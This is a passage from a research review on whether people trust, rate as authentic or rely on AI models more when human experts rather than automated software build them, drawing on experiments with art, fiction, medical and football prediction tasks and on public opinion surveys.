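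### What else differed between the two trainers

The two versions differ in more than whether humans were involved. A team of data scientists also has expertise, members who can check each other's work, and somebody to blame if the model fails. The phrase "without human intervention" removes all of this, so the gap of 0.28 standard deviations could come from any of these differences or from a mixture.

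Separating these factors would take more versions of the text. One could describe a model built by a team of amateurs, to test whether expertise matters, and another could describe a model built by a single data scientist, to test whether teamwork matters. A third could test accountability by describing an automatically built model that a hospital or court had checked and taken responsibility for. If ratings then rose to the level of the data-scientist version, this would indicate that participants cared about whether someone was accountable for the model rather than whether people had built it.

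Most importantly, participants weren't told how accurate either model was, and they could reasonably have assumed that professionals had built the better one. Ashoori and Weisz cite evidence that automatic methods can match or beat data scientists, but participants had no way of knowing this. The type of trainer most affected perceived technical competence, as one would expect if people were guessing about quality. In the terms of Jussupow and colleagues, at least part of the effect probably reflects perceived capabilities rather than human involvement itself. Telling participants that both models were equally accurate would show how much of the gap remains. Any remaining gap might reflect a preference for human origins, perhaps because people see human work as more authentic, an idea that the psychologist Arthur Jago has explored.

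A human touch in the wording does not seem to be enough to raise trust, so the mere mention of people may not have made the text more appealing. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI systems, written in language that either made the system sound human or avoided doing so. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the humanlike versions. This evidence is indirect, because making a machine sound human is different from stating that humans made it.

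The contrast is also more extreme than most real cases, in which people and software share the work. A label such as "built by data scientists with automated software" would probably change ratings less than "without human intervention" did, since experts would still be involved and responsible.

Real builders may also affect trust more than anonymous ones. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision-Making*, Vereschak, Bailly and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people subject to AI-assisted decisions. They found that other people influenced trust in a system more than the system's own features did. In the 2019 ratings, however, interpretability and information about training both outranked the trainer and the decider. Fourteen interviews are little evidence against 640 ratings, but the two findings may not conflict. A patient may know and trust the doctor who recommends a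 system, whereas the 2019 ratings concerned an anonymous "team of data scientists" in a hypothetical scenario.

Ashoori and Weisz acknowledge that their participants were all English speakers from English-speaking countries, and that they didn't measure participants' familiarity with AI. Some opinions may therefore rest on mistaken ideas of what AI can do. They also tested only very low and very high stakes, where a bad decision could mean a disappointing dinner or an unjust prison sentence, and nothing in between, such as a loan or job application. The trainer effect didn't differ consistently between the two, which is some reason to expect it in decisions with intermediate stakes.

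The experiment's age is another limitation. In 2019 few people had knowingly used an AI system that could write or hold a conversation, let alone one that could build other models. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have now used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Familiarity could make automatic training seem ordinary, or it could have the opposite effect if people have seen their chatbot make things up. No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison, so the direction of any change is unknown.

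### Surveys on AI that builds AI

Public surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover closely related subjects but don't test this one. The closest is a YouGov poll of 2,344 UK adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 63% supported prohibiting AI that could "recursively self-improve", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself, using the abilities it gains each time. This involves AI building AI, but the question was about banning a dangerous capability, and ControlAI groups it with AI that could break out of its environment, which 75% wanted to prohibit. Someone could support both bans and still accept a heart-disease model that a hospital's software had trained automatically.

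In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They worried about a feedback loop in which AI becomes steadily better at improving AI. This concern is different from whether a particular model deserves less trust because no data scientist trained it.

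Other polls are about control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults want keeping AI under human control to be a high priority for the government. Of the 1,007 likely US voters surveyed for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But a model can have or lack an off switch whether data scientists or agents built it.

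Surveys about who should decide show much stronger preferences than the 2019 experiment, in which rated trustworthiness moved by only 0.1 points when Ashoori and Weisz varied the decider. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on parole, loans or hiring without human supervision, according to Rutgers. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate, and found that 81% would rather rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

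The difference in method may explain much of this. Quinnipiac's respondents chose between options shown side by side, whereas participants in the experiment read about one decider at a time, among five other statements. A preference that is obvious in a direct choice can nearly disappear when people rate each option separately. If a pollster asked people to choose between a sentencing model built by a team of data scientists and one that software had built by itself, a large majority might likewise choose the data scientists' model, even though ratings of the two differed by only 0.28 standard deviations when people rated them separately.

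## Whether human origins make a model's work seem authentic

Someone could prefer a model built by data scientists without believing it is more accurate. Many people would pay more for a handmade mug than for a factory copy that holds the same amount of coffee. Researchers explain such preferences partly by perceived authenticity, the degree to which people judge a piece of work or its maker to be genuine. If human involvement makes a model's work seem more genuine, authenticity could explain some of the 0.28-standard-deviation gap between the two trainers in Ashoori and Weisz's experiment.

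### Type and moral authenticity

*Authenticity* (Lehman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three meanings of "authentic." A person or thing can be authentic by conforming to the norms of a category, by behaving consistently with inner values, or by having a genuine connection to a particular person, place or time.

Type authenticity means conforming to a category. Carroll and O'Connor, in *Comment on "Algorithms and Authenticity" by Arthur S. Jago*, give the example of a Thai restaurant that is just what people expect. Moral authenticity means acting on values one really holds. If the restaurant's owner refused to serve farmed shrimp because she thought the farms ruined the coast, and lost customers over it, she would be morally authentic even if half her menu were Italian. A typical Thai restaurant would still have type authenticity if it belonged to an investor with no interest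 in the food.

A heart-disease model has type authenticity if it does what people expect of a diagnostic program. Moral authenticity is harder for it to achieve. A cardiologist who advises against a profitable operation because she thinks the patient doesn't need it acts on her values. Most people think a model that gives the same advice has no values of its own, although the people who built it have them.

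In his 2019 article "Algorithms and Authenticity", Arthur Jago found that people see work by algorithms as less authentic than work by humans. According to Carroll and O'Connor, most of this deficit was moral. People didn't mind algorithms doing analysis, but were less happy with them doing tasks that seemed to call for values and principles. How much of the deficit was moral is less certain than the deficit itself, because Jago measured each of two kinds of authenticity with only two questionnaire items, which he called ad hoc.

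Jago also found that a human could reduce the deficit. According to *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), people judged a work more authentic if a human had guided the algorithm than if the algorithm had created it alone. This is weaker than the claim that a model seems more authentic when experts help to train it. The paper describes the guide only as "a human", without mentioning expertise. Guidance could also mean work that plays no part in building the model, such as correcting drafts or choosing the best of ten finished songs.

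### Stories about an AI's makers

In *Generating authenticity in automated work*, Jago, Carroll and Lin (2022) compared two ways to make an AI's work seem authentic: telling people about the humans who created the AI, and presenting the AI itself as humanlike. Over three studies, they found strong evidence that stories about the AI's human origins made its work seem more authentic, and much less evidence that simple humanlike touches did so to the same degree.

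These experiments used a fictional AI that the researchers named Cyrill. Its jobs included designing graphic art, helping doctors interpret a confusing X-ray, recommending products and working as a security guard, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Beyer, 2022). Because the researchers used many jobs, the result is less likely to depend on something peculiar to one of them.

In one experiment, participants read that the developer of an AI called Cyrill was a famous Stanford computer scientist and AI pioneer who had "put a great deal of thought and effort into Cyrill". The text came with a photo, supposedly of the developer. Participants then rated how authentic Cyrill's work would be, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.18, higher than for any other description of the AI. The origin story still led to higher authenticity ratings when the researchers replaced Cyrill's name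 with "this AI" and made the competing description more humanlike. According to Beyer, Carroll had not expected origin stories to have such a strong effect.

This result is consistent with an experiment by Inie, Druga and colleagues, in which describing AI systems as humanlike did not raise trust overall. Making a machine resemble a person seems to have less effect than pointing to a person behind it.

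However, the 2022 experiments measured the effect of mentioning an AI's human makers. They didn't compare AI built by humans with AI built by software. Someone who read nothing about Cyrill's developer would probably still have assumed that there was one, so the story added detail and drew attention to something participants already half knew. By contrast, half of Ashoori and Weisz's texts said that no humans had intervened.

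In their fourth study, Jago, Carroll and Lin found that prompting people to consider an AI's human origins could make its work seem more authentic, even though the AI hadn't changed and people had learned nothing new about it.

A company that sells AutoML software could presumably use the same trick by inviting patients to think about the engineers who wrote the software. A heart-disease model built with it might then seem more authentic, even though those engineers made no decisions about heart disease. If so, seeming authentic is poor evidence of how much human judgment went into a particular model.

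### Prestige, effort and a face

At least three things in the story about the Stanford scientist could each have raised the rating on its own. The developer is prestigious and worked hard, and a photo makes the developer visible as a person.

Prestige could matter because it suggests competence. If a pioneer of AI built Cyrill, Cyrill is probably good at its job, and people may be reluctant to call good work fake. Effort also affects how people judge art. Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, cites research on the "effort heuristic", the tendency to rate a work more highly if it seems to have taken more time and labour. The photo might matter because an individual's intentions are easier to imagine than an anonymous company's.

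As with the 2019 texts, researchers would need versions that change one detail at a time to separate these, such as one about an unknown programmer who worked just as hard. In the most informative version for AutoML, the famous scientist would load a table of data, press "run" and accept whatever the software produced. If Cyrill still scored about 5.18, participants would be responding to the scientist's name rather than to the work of building a model.

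The fourth study makes prestige less likely to explain the whole effect, since a prompt to think about human origins needn't mention anyone famous. But people may assume the creators are prestigious anyway. If asked to imagine who created an AI, many would probably picture a brilliant engineer. Some of Ashoori and Weisz's participants drew similar conclusions from the words "data scientists" alone.

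It is also unclear which kind of authenticity the story raised. The researchers didn't define the word for participants, and Carroll told Beyer that if people say something is authentic, he takes them at their word. That is reasonable for measuring a general impression, but it means that 5.18 could reflect any of the three meanings. The most obvious is connection to a person, which the story supplies. The line about thought and effort might also suggest that the developer cared about the work, which is closer to moral authenticity. If the story mainly adds a connection, it compensates for the moral deficit that Jago found in 2019 but doesn't remove it. A patient could believe that a caring scientist built the heart-disease model and still think that a machine should not decide who gets a transplant.

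### Two algorithms with different histories

Jago mostly compared algorithms with humans. Carroll and O'Connor wonder what happens when all the alternatives are algorithms, which is closer to the choice between data scientists and software. Their example is the computer models that forecast hurricanes. News reports present these models as equally sterile, but Carroll and O'Connor suspect that some would seem more authentic than others if people knew the stories of their development and their assumptions.

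The 2022 experiments partly answer this question, since the same AI seemed more authentic with a human story than without one. They don't show whether people would distinguish between two models that each had a history, such as one that meteorologists refined over twenty storm seasons and one that an AI agent produced in a weekend. Ashoori and Weisz compared two models with different origins, but they asked about trust and competence rather than authenticity. Nobody appears to have asked about authenticity in such a comparison.

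Such histories may not matter much for hurricanes, because forecasters can check a model's predictions against where storms went. Someone deciding whether to evacuate should care far more about that record than about who built the model. Histories may have more influence when there is no record to check, as with a new model, or when accuracy is not the main concern, as with a song.

Carroll and O'Connor suggest another reading of Jago's results, in which people respond less to algorithms themselves than to the difference between human and non-human. On this reading, the details of a model's development would matter only to the extent that they made it seem more human in origin. The meteorologists' twenty seasons of work would help because people did the work, while a story about an AI agent's twenty thousand careful experiments would not help. An experiment could test this by giving a human-built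 model and an AI-built model stories of equal length and effort.

They also doubt that fitting a category is enough to make a machine acceptable. Diners might not be comfortable with a robot cook in their favourite Thai restaurant, even if it made comparable dishes. Similarly, a model could produce reports exactly like a cardiologist's and still bother patients who expected a cardiologist to write them.

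### Training an AI compared with using one

Research on art offers some evidence about which kinds of human involvement matter. In Messer's first experiment, 278 people looked at the same landscape painting and read a description of how the artist had made it. The descriptions varied in whether she thought of the idea herself or brainstormed with a chatbot, and in whether she designed the layout herself or arranged compositions that an AI tool supplied. In every version, she painted the picture in oil on canvas.

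| Source of the idea | Source of the layout | Average authenticity rating | Average liking out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist alone | Artist alone | 5.53 | 7.90 |
| Artist with a chatbot | Artist alone | 4.08 | 7.40 |
| Artist alone | Artist with an AI tool | 3.52 | 6.35 |
| Artist with a chatbot | Artist with an AI tool | 2.87 | 7.01 |

When the idea was the artist's own, using AI for the layout lowered authenticity by 2.0 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations. This is much larger than the trainer effect on trust, though the comparison is loose because the studies measured different things. AI help with the layout also lowered authenticity more than AI help with the idea did (partial eta squared of 0.30 and 0.15). People seem to care about which steps a human carried out as well as whether a human took part. Liking didn't simply follow authenticity, since the least authentic version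 was not the least liked.

Messer's second experiment is more relevant to building models, because the human input came during training. Its 116 participants read about an artist who used AI to generate landscapes, chose one and painted it on canvas. In the basic version, he typed instructions into a commercial image generator. In the second, he first trained the AI on a selection of his own images, which raised the average authenticity rating from 3.00 to 3.81 (*d* = 0.56). A third version added that he wanted to see nature through the machine's eyes and combine its view with a human one. Its average rating was 4.32, not significantly higher than with training alone.

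The artist's contribution here resembles what domain experts most often do in machine learning, which is supply data. The training made no difference to how much people liked the paintings, and the paintings earned clearly more recognition as art only when participants also read about the artist's vision. With roughly 39 people per version, the true effect of training on authenticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations.

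Training the AI probably didn't restore all the authenticity lost by using it. Messer's second experiment had no version without AI, but the other two did. In those, AI help lowered authenticity by 2.0 to 2.4 points when the artist had the original idea or set out to make art. A gain of 0.8 points would recover between a third and two-fifths of that loss. This estimate is rough because participants saw different pictures in each experiment.

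The result also may not apply beyond artists. The man who trained the AI also chose the image, painted it and presented it as his own work. Training the AI gave him more control over work meant to express his view of the world. Patients don't look for self-expression when a model trained by a cardiologist analyzes their scans.

Messer's third experiment suggests that authenticity matters less for practical products. When 159 people judged pictures intended as art, AI assistance lowered perceived authenticity by 2.4 points. For pictures intended for sale on stock-image websites, the drop was only 1.2 points, and AI assistance had almost no effect on recognition. Most machine-learning models are more like stock images than art, because people want them for what they do.

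Experiments on creative writing are less encouraging about human involvement. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on sixteen experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, with 27,491 participants in total. Participants consistently rated the same text lower if they believed AI had written it. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by changing the characters, praising the AI's abilities and giving it a name and gender, but nothing worked reliably.

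Some participants read that a person had written the story using AI as a tool, and they judged it as harshly as participants who believed AI had written it alone. In the last experiment, the stories had actually won a writing competition held before or around the arrival of ChatGPT. Compared with a purely human label, an AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label that credited a person using AI lowered it by 0.390. With 1,572 participants, a large advantage for the human collaborator would probably have shown up in the results.

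Raj and colleagues tested a different kind of involvement from Messer, which could explain why their results seem to contradict Messer's. They described a person who *used* an AI, while Messer described a person who *trained* one. Messer's basic version also had a person using AI, and it received the lowest authenticity rating of the three versions. Both sets of results would make sense if people gave little credit for operating a ready-made system and more for shaping it.

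Other explanations are possible. Messer's participants learned in some detail what the artist did, whereas the writing experiments credited an anonymous "participant in a prior study" with using AI, without saying how. Readers may have assumed that this person typed one sentence and copied the result. An experiment describing a writer who trained an AI on her own notebooks would show whether the detail or the training makes the difference. Messer's experiment also had a small sample, so the effect of training needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

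People can be more generous when they judge the person instead of the work. UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?*, which describes a later paper by Jago, reports that people gave producers more credit when AI helped them than when another person gave the same help. If this extends to model building, a data scientist who relies heavily on AutoML might receive more credit for the model than one who relies on a colleague. The public might then keep calling a model the data scientist's work after software had taken over most of the choices.

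### Does authenticity amount to trust?

Raj and colleagues found that authenticity was the most consistent explanation for the lower ratings. In every experiment that measured it, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and the label's effect was no longer significant once they controlled for authenticity. This is suggestive, but the same readers gave both ratings within minutes of each other, so someone who had already decided a story was dull may have called it inauthentic for that reason. Enjoying a story is also different from trusting its author.

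Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability, but authenticity requires neither. A gallery visitor can find a painting deeply authentic with nothing at stake. An authentic person may also not deserve trust. A doctor who sincerely believes in a useless remedy is morally authentic, but her patients would be unwise to trust her treatment. People also trust things that have no values, such as thermometers.

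Authenticity might still contribute to trust. *The illusion of empathy* describes authenticity as a match between someone's inner state and what they express, and says it fosters trust, especially when people want reassurance, as in a health crisis. A patient who receives a frightening diagnosis may need to believe that the person delivering it means well. If a model delivers it, the patient would have to believe this about the people behind the model.

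Lee and See's account of trust in automation allows for this, because they say that trust can rest on a system's performance, on how it works, or on its purpose, meaning what its designers intended it to do. A story about a system's makers is evidence about its purpose. A patient would have good reason to feel differently about a model after learning that cardiologists built it to catch missed cases, rather than that an insurer built it to reject claims. That information would be much weaker evidence about how often the model is right.

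Sentencing someone to prison calls for values in a way that choosing a dinner mostly doesn't. So if authenticity explained the preference for data scientists in the 2019 ratings, and if the authenticity deficit is mostly moral, human training should have mattered more for prison sentences than for meal plans. It didn't consistently matter more, which suggests that authenticity explains little of that preference. A study that measured both authenticity and trust would be much better evidence.

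In such a study, researchers could offer people two equally accurate heart-disease models and tell them about the makers of only one. They could then ask how authentic each model's work seemed and how much people trusted it, and record which model's advice people followed. If learning about the makers made a model's work seem more authentic but didn't increase trust or reliance, that information would have little use outside marketing. Jago, Carroll and Lin accept that authenticity may matter more in some settings than others. For example, Beyer writes that customers whose problem has been solved may not care whether the customer service bot seemed genuine.

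### What people say they would pay and what they do pay

Jago, Carroll and Lin looked at some practical consequences of authenticity by showing people a painting generated by an algorithm and giving some of them a short description of the artist behind it. Those who read the description found the painting more authentic, were willing to pay more for it, and were more likely to recommend the painting and the algorithm for awards. But they were no more likely to think that a university should display the painting in a museum.

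These answers were about what participants would do or recommend. *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which readers had to give up money or time to finish a story. Abel and Johnson asked GPT-4 for a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and recruited more than 650 people to read the first half. They told half of the readers that AI had written it and misled the others into believing that Brown had. All the readers could then see the ending if they gave up part of their pay or did a dull transcription task.

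Readers who knew AI had written the story rated it as less authentic, more predictable and less atmospheric. Yet they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as readers who thought Brown had written it, and they spent no less time reading. Afterwards, almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for the same story if AI rather than a human had written it, which suggests that many people wrongly predict their own behaviour.

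With about 325 readers in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations in what they were willing to pay. It found no significant difference, so any real one is probably small. Raj and colleagues also found that an AI label made no significant difference when 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another story. That evidence is weaker because the label clearly lowered the story's appeal only when the researchers had given the AI a human personality.

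The results for paintings and stories may both be right. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, while someone buying a painting might reasonably pay for its history, which they would own along with the canvas. But the painting result could shrink if participants had to spend their own money, so until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to treat the result as evidence of what people say.

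A prediction about heart disease is more like the end of the story than the painting, because people want it for what it tells them. If the same pattern holds, patients might call a model built by doctors more authentic but act on its advice no more often than on any other model's. Kornowicz and Thommes found a similar gap between preferring expert-built models and relying on them.

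## Preferring an expert-built model and relying on it

Kornowicz and Thommes measured preference and reliance in the same experiment. Some participants chose who would select a model's inputs, others had no choice, and everyone then decided whether to follow the model's advice. Participants preferred models that an expert had helped to build, but they didn't follow those models' advice significantly more often.

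### Three ways to select a model's inputs

The experiment varied whether an algorithm, an expert or both carried out feature selection, one step in the pipeline. Human knowledge can improve this step. Kornowicz and Thommes cite a study in which features drawn from published research made a heart-disease model significantly more accurate. A hospital could use both an expert and an algorithm by merging a cardiologist's list of features with the algorithm's, or by having the cardiologist remove measurements that make no medical sense before the algorithm tests the rest. The best method depends on the data, so participants had no obvious right choice.

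In August 2023, the researchers recruited 265 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid studies. After 29 withdrew and 20 failed comprehension or attention checks, 216 remained. Each judged 20 patients and 20 football matches. For the matches, they used statistics such as shots and possession to judge whether the home team had won. Participants received £5 plus 20 pence for each correct answer, and didn't learn how well they had done until the end.

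For each patient or match, participants saw twelve pieces of information, with the six that the model used highlighted. The researchers randomly assigned 107 participants to read that an algorithm, "an expert in the respective domain" or both had selected those six. The other 109 chose a selection method for each task.

The participants' choice did not affect the model. Kornowicz and Thommes had already picked the six inputs with several feature-selection algorithms, and everyone received advice from the same heart-disease model and the same football model. Someone who asked for a medical expert therefore got the same advice as someone who asked for an algorithm. This misled the participants, but it means that only the description could cause a difference in reliance between people assigned to each method.

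### What participants chose

The 109 people who had a choice made 218 choices between them:

| Task | Algorithm | Expert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18 (16.5%) | 40 (36.7%) | 51 (46.8%) |
| Football | 26 (23.9%) | 30 (27.5%) | 53 (48.6%) |
| Total | 44 (20.2%) | 70 (32.1%) | 104 (47.7%) |

The overall order of preference was "both", then "expert", then "algorithm", but neither task clearly shows that order. For heart disease, few people wanted an algorithm alone, but the lead of "both" over "expert" could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25). For football, "both" was the clear favourite, and "expert" and "algorithm" were about equally popular (*p* = 0.59). People apparently thought that a medical expert knew something an algorithm would miss, and were less sure about a football expert.

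The totals are also less certain than they look. The researchers treated the 218 choices as independent in their tests, but each person made two of them, and someone who likes experts may well have chosen an expert-built model both times.

People who described themselves as more willing to take risks were less likely to choose an expert alone. Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that expert selection may seem the conservative option, which is plausible. But they tested about a dozen personal characteristics, so one or two could have looked important by chance.

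### How often participants followed the advice

Participants saw the model's answer only when it contradicted their own, which happened 2,669 times. They switched to the model's answer in 45% of these cases (54% for heart disease and 38% for football).

Participants would have done better with roughly the reverse. When they disagreed with the heart-disease model, it was right 53% of the time, so switching to its answer hardly helped. When they disagreed with the football model, it was right 69% of the time, but their final answers were right in only 46% of those cases. These disagreements covered only about 7 of the 20 matches, though, so always switching would have earned the average participant only about 33 pence more.

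Neither who had supposedly selected the inputs nor being allowed to choose had a significant effect on switching. The researchers estimated these effects with a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for people's confidence and personal characteristics. Its results are in log-odds, which the following table converts roughly into percentage points. The last column shows how large a true difference would have to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

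| Comparison | Estimated difference in switching | 95% confidence interval | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert minus algorithm | +4 points | −3 to +11 | 10 |
| Both minus algorithm | +4 points | −3 to +11 | 9 |
| Both minus expert | 0 points | −6 to +5 | 8 |
| Chose a method minus had no choice | +3 points | −4 to +9 | 9 |

### What groups of this size could detect

Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that users "rely equally on all methods", but their figures support a weaker claim. The confidence intervals rule out an effect as large as the 18-point difference between the two tasks, but an expert's involvement could still have raised reliance by several points. The estimates lean slightly towards the methods people preferred, with reliance lowest for the algorithm.

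The table may also flatter the experiment, because it pools everyone. Among people who had a choice, those who picked an expert may differ from those who picked an algorithm in ways that also affect how readily they take advice. Only the 107 people without a choice provide a properly random comparison, and there were about 36 of them for each method. Judging from the published estimates, individual switching rates had a standard deviation of very roughly 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 36 is then:

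25 × √(1/36 + 1/36) ≈ 6 percentage points

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that is between 16 and 17 points, so the random comparison could have missed even a fairly large effect.

The true effect is probably much smaller than that. The trainer effect in Ashoori and Weisz's experiment might be only about 0.12 standard deviations in reliance, or a 3-point increase in switching with a standard deviation of 25 points. Even the pooled analysis could reliably detect only differences about three times as large. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about nine times as many people, or nearly 2,000, because precision improves with the square root of the number of participants.

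### Why people might not act on their preference

The small sample can't fully explain why reliance showed no sign of following preference. The preference itself was easy to detect among only 109 people, with more than twice as many choices for "both" as for "algorithm". If reliance had followed preference at all closely, some sign of it should have appeared too.

One reason for the difference could be that choosing "both" cost nothing extra, and getting an algorithm as well as an expert sounds better than getting either alone. Participants still had some reason to choose carefully, since they thought their choice could affect the quality of the advice and they earned money for correct answers. The researchers suggest that people may have considered "both" the most advanced option and therefore the most acceptable. If it had cost participants 50 pence of their bonus, far fewer might have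 chosen it. Abel and Johnson's readers also showed a stronger preference for a human author in what they said than in what they paid.

As with the Quinnipiac poll and the 2019 ratings, part of the gap may arise because people who had a choice saw the methods side by side, while people without one read about a single method. Researchers could test this by describing all three methods to everyone before telling each person which one they had.

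Participants also had better evidence than the description when they decided whether to switch. They could see which six inputs the model used and judge whether those made sense. A participant who noticed that the heart-disease model left out smoking had a reason to doubt it, regardless of who had selected the inputs. Kornowicz and Thommes think the selection method was only a minor clue by comparison. They also mention that participants may have weighed the methods carefully when choosing but paid less attention to such details while working through the tasks.

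For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a 100-point scale, people were about half a percentage point less likely to switch. A participant who was 20 points less confident about one patient than another was therefore about 10 percentage points more likely to switch for that patient, a larger difference than any estimated effect of the selection method. Together, the visible inputs and people's own confidence seem the most convincing explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Hiding the inputs would test it, but would make the task less realistic.

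The study had no participants who stated a preference and then used a model they hadn't preferred, which limits what it can show. People with a choice always believed they had got what they asked for, and the researchers didn't ask the others what they wanted. The effect of getting one's preferred method can therefore be tested only indirectly, by checking whether people with a choice relied on the advice more than the others, about a third of whom would have received their favourite method by luck. The estimated gain was 3 points, but the data are also consistent with a true gain from getting one's preferred method of up to 14 points. Cheng and Chouldechova, by contrast, found that people were less averse to an algorithm if they could choose how it was trained, but not if they could only change its inputs.

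The participants were members of the public rather than doctors or football analysts. Kornowicz and Thommes expect professionals to behave much the same unless they also know about machine learning. A cardiologist might pay even less attention to the description, because she could judge the six inputs herself.

The preference could still matter outside the experiment. Every participant received the model's advice whether they wanted it or not, but a clinic can refuse to buy a model and a patient can refuse to use an app. A clinic comparing two products has a choice, as 109 of the participants did. If only one product's brochure mentions cardiologists, the clinic may buy that product, even if its doctors would follow either model equally often.

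### Combining experts with software

Kornowicz and Thommes expected "both" to be popular partly because of research on professionals who use decision aids (tools that recommend a decision). In *Consumer reactions to professionals who use decision aids*, Palmeira and Spassova (2015) ran three online experiments on professionals who relied on their own expertise, on a decision aid or on both. People reacted badly to the aid only when it replaced the expert's judgment. When they could compare the two, they preferred an expert who also used an aid to one who worked alone.

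Palmeira and Spassova's result resembles the preference for combined feature selection. However, their professionals could overrule the aid when making a recommendation, whereas an expert who selected a model's inputs can't overrule its later predictions. People may prefer the combination in both cases simply because they like having more than one source of knowledge.

Other evidence gives reason to doubt that people generally like combinations of human and AI. Medical Xpress' *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice if they suspect AI involvement* (2024) describes an experiment by psychologists at the University of Würzburg in which people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor. People's reactions probably depend on what the alternative is. Adding an AI can seem like a loss to someone who would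 otherwise get advice from a doctor, but Kornowicz and Thommes's participants were going to get advice from an AI anyway, so an expert could only seem like an addition.

Combining an expert with an algorithm may also be less appealing when the two disagree. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants consulted a "Dr. Alex", actually an AI, who got a second opinion from a chatbot. Participants had more confidence in the doctor's recommendation when the chatbot agreed, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. Both effects appeared only when the doctor seemed humanlike. Participants in the feature-selection experiment never learned whether the expert and the algorithm had chosen the same six inputs. People might trust a model more if they are told that the two agreed on the inputs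 than if they are told that the two disagreed, even though an expert who catches an algorithm's mistakes is useful.

### Does a prestigious institution help?

A hospital that advertises an expert-built model might also name the institution behind it. Kornowicz and Thommes remark that people "do not even differentiate between prestigious and non-prestigious institutional affiliations", but the paper they cite for this, *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), examined what people think of doctors who use diagnostic software. The remark can sound like a finding about who trained a model because it comes just after a mention of models trained by data scientists.

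Arkes and colleagues asked students to imagine that they might have a broken ankle or a blood clot in a deep vein. The students then read about a visit to a doctor who used either no software, unspecified software or software from a prestigious medical centre. The researchers repeated the ankle experiment with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. They also asked 131 medical students about doctors who followed or rejected the software's recommendation. In every experiment, participants gave the doctor who used no software the highest rating for diagnostic ability.

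Doctors who used software with a prestigious origin were still not rated above doctors who used none. But people were judging the doctor's ability, and needing help can count against someone however good the help is. *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* points out that the doctors in the earlier study reached the same diagnosis with and without software, which made the unaided doctor look like the better diagnostician. Its own participants instead rated their satisfaction and whether they would recommend the doctor, and they preferred doctors who followed the software's advice to doctors who didn't.

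None of this shows whether prestige would make people trust the software itself. The story about Cyrill's famous developer made the AI's work seem more authentic, but prestige may not have been the reason. Familiarity might increase trust more than fame does. *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*, a survey of Saudi patients with high blood pressure, found that those more involved with the health ministry's digital services were more likely to trust a physician chatbot's guidance. The survey can't show that the ministry's involvement caused this trust, since people who are comfortable with health apps may be more inclined to trust both the ministry's services and the chatbot.

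### Showing people the quality of the work

An expert's name is an indirect sign of good work. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested a more direct sign by showing people some of the labelled data. Their 430 participants saw a website for an AI that was said to recognise emotions in photos of faces and to have learned from nearly 10,000 images that volunteers had labelled with emotions such as joy or anger.

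Some participants watched a crowd worker label three faces, some saw the labelling page but couldn't use it, and some labelled the faces themselves. Everyone then saw a sample of the training data. For about half of the participants, every label in the sample was correct. For the rest, half of the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces were labelled "happy".

Correct labels raised the rated credibility of the training data by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible also tended to trust the AI more. Through this increase in credibility, correct labels were associated with 0.66 points more trust in the AI's competence, 1.46 points more emotional trust and 1.97 points more of what Chen and Sundar call behavioural trust. Behavioural trust is also a rating, of how willing people would be to act on the AI's judgments. Participants didn't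 have to act on those judgments, so these results are about attitudes rather than reliance.

Label quality had a similar effect whether a crowd worker or the participant had done the labelling. Chen and Sundar suspect that the difference in quality was too obvious for the labeller's identity to matter, since anyone can see that a smiling face isn't sad. This supports the idea that people stop caring who did the work once they can check it, and it fits Ashoori and Weisz's finding that information about training mattered more than the trainer.

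However, none of the labellers was an expert. A better test of expert involvement would use data that laypeople can't check, such as X-rays with faint signs of disease. Participants who can't judge the labels themselves might care a great deal whether a radiologist or an anonymous volunteer supplied them.

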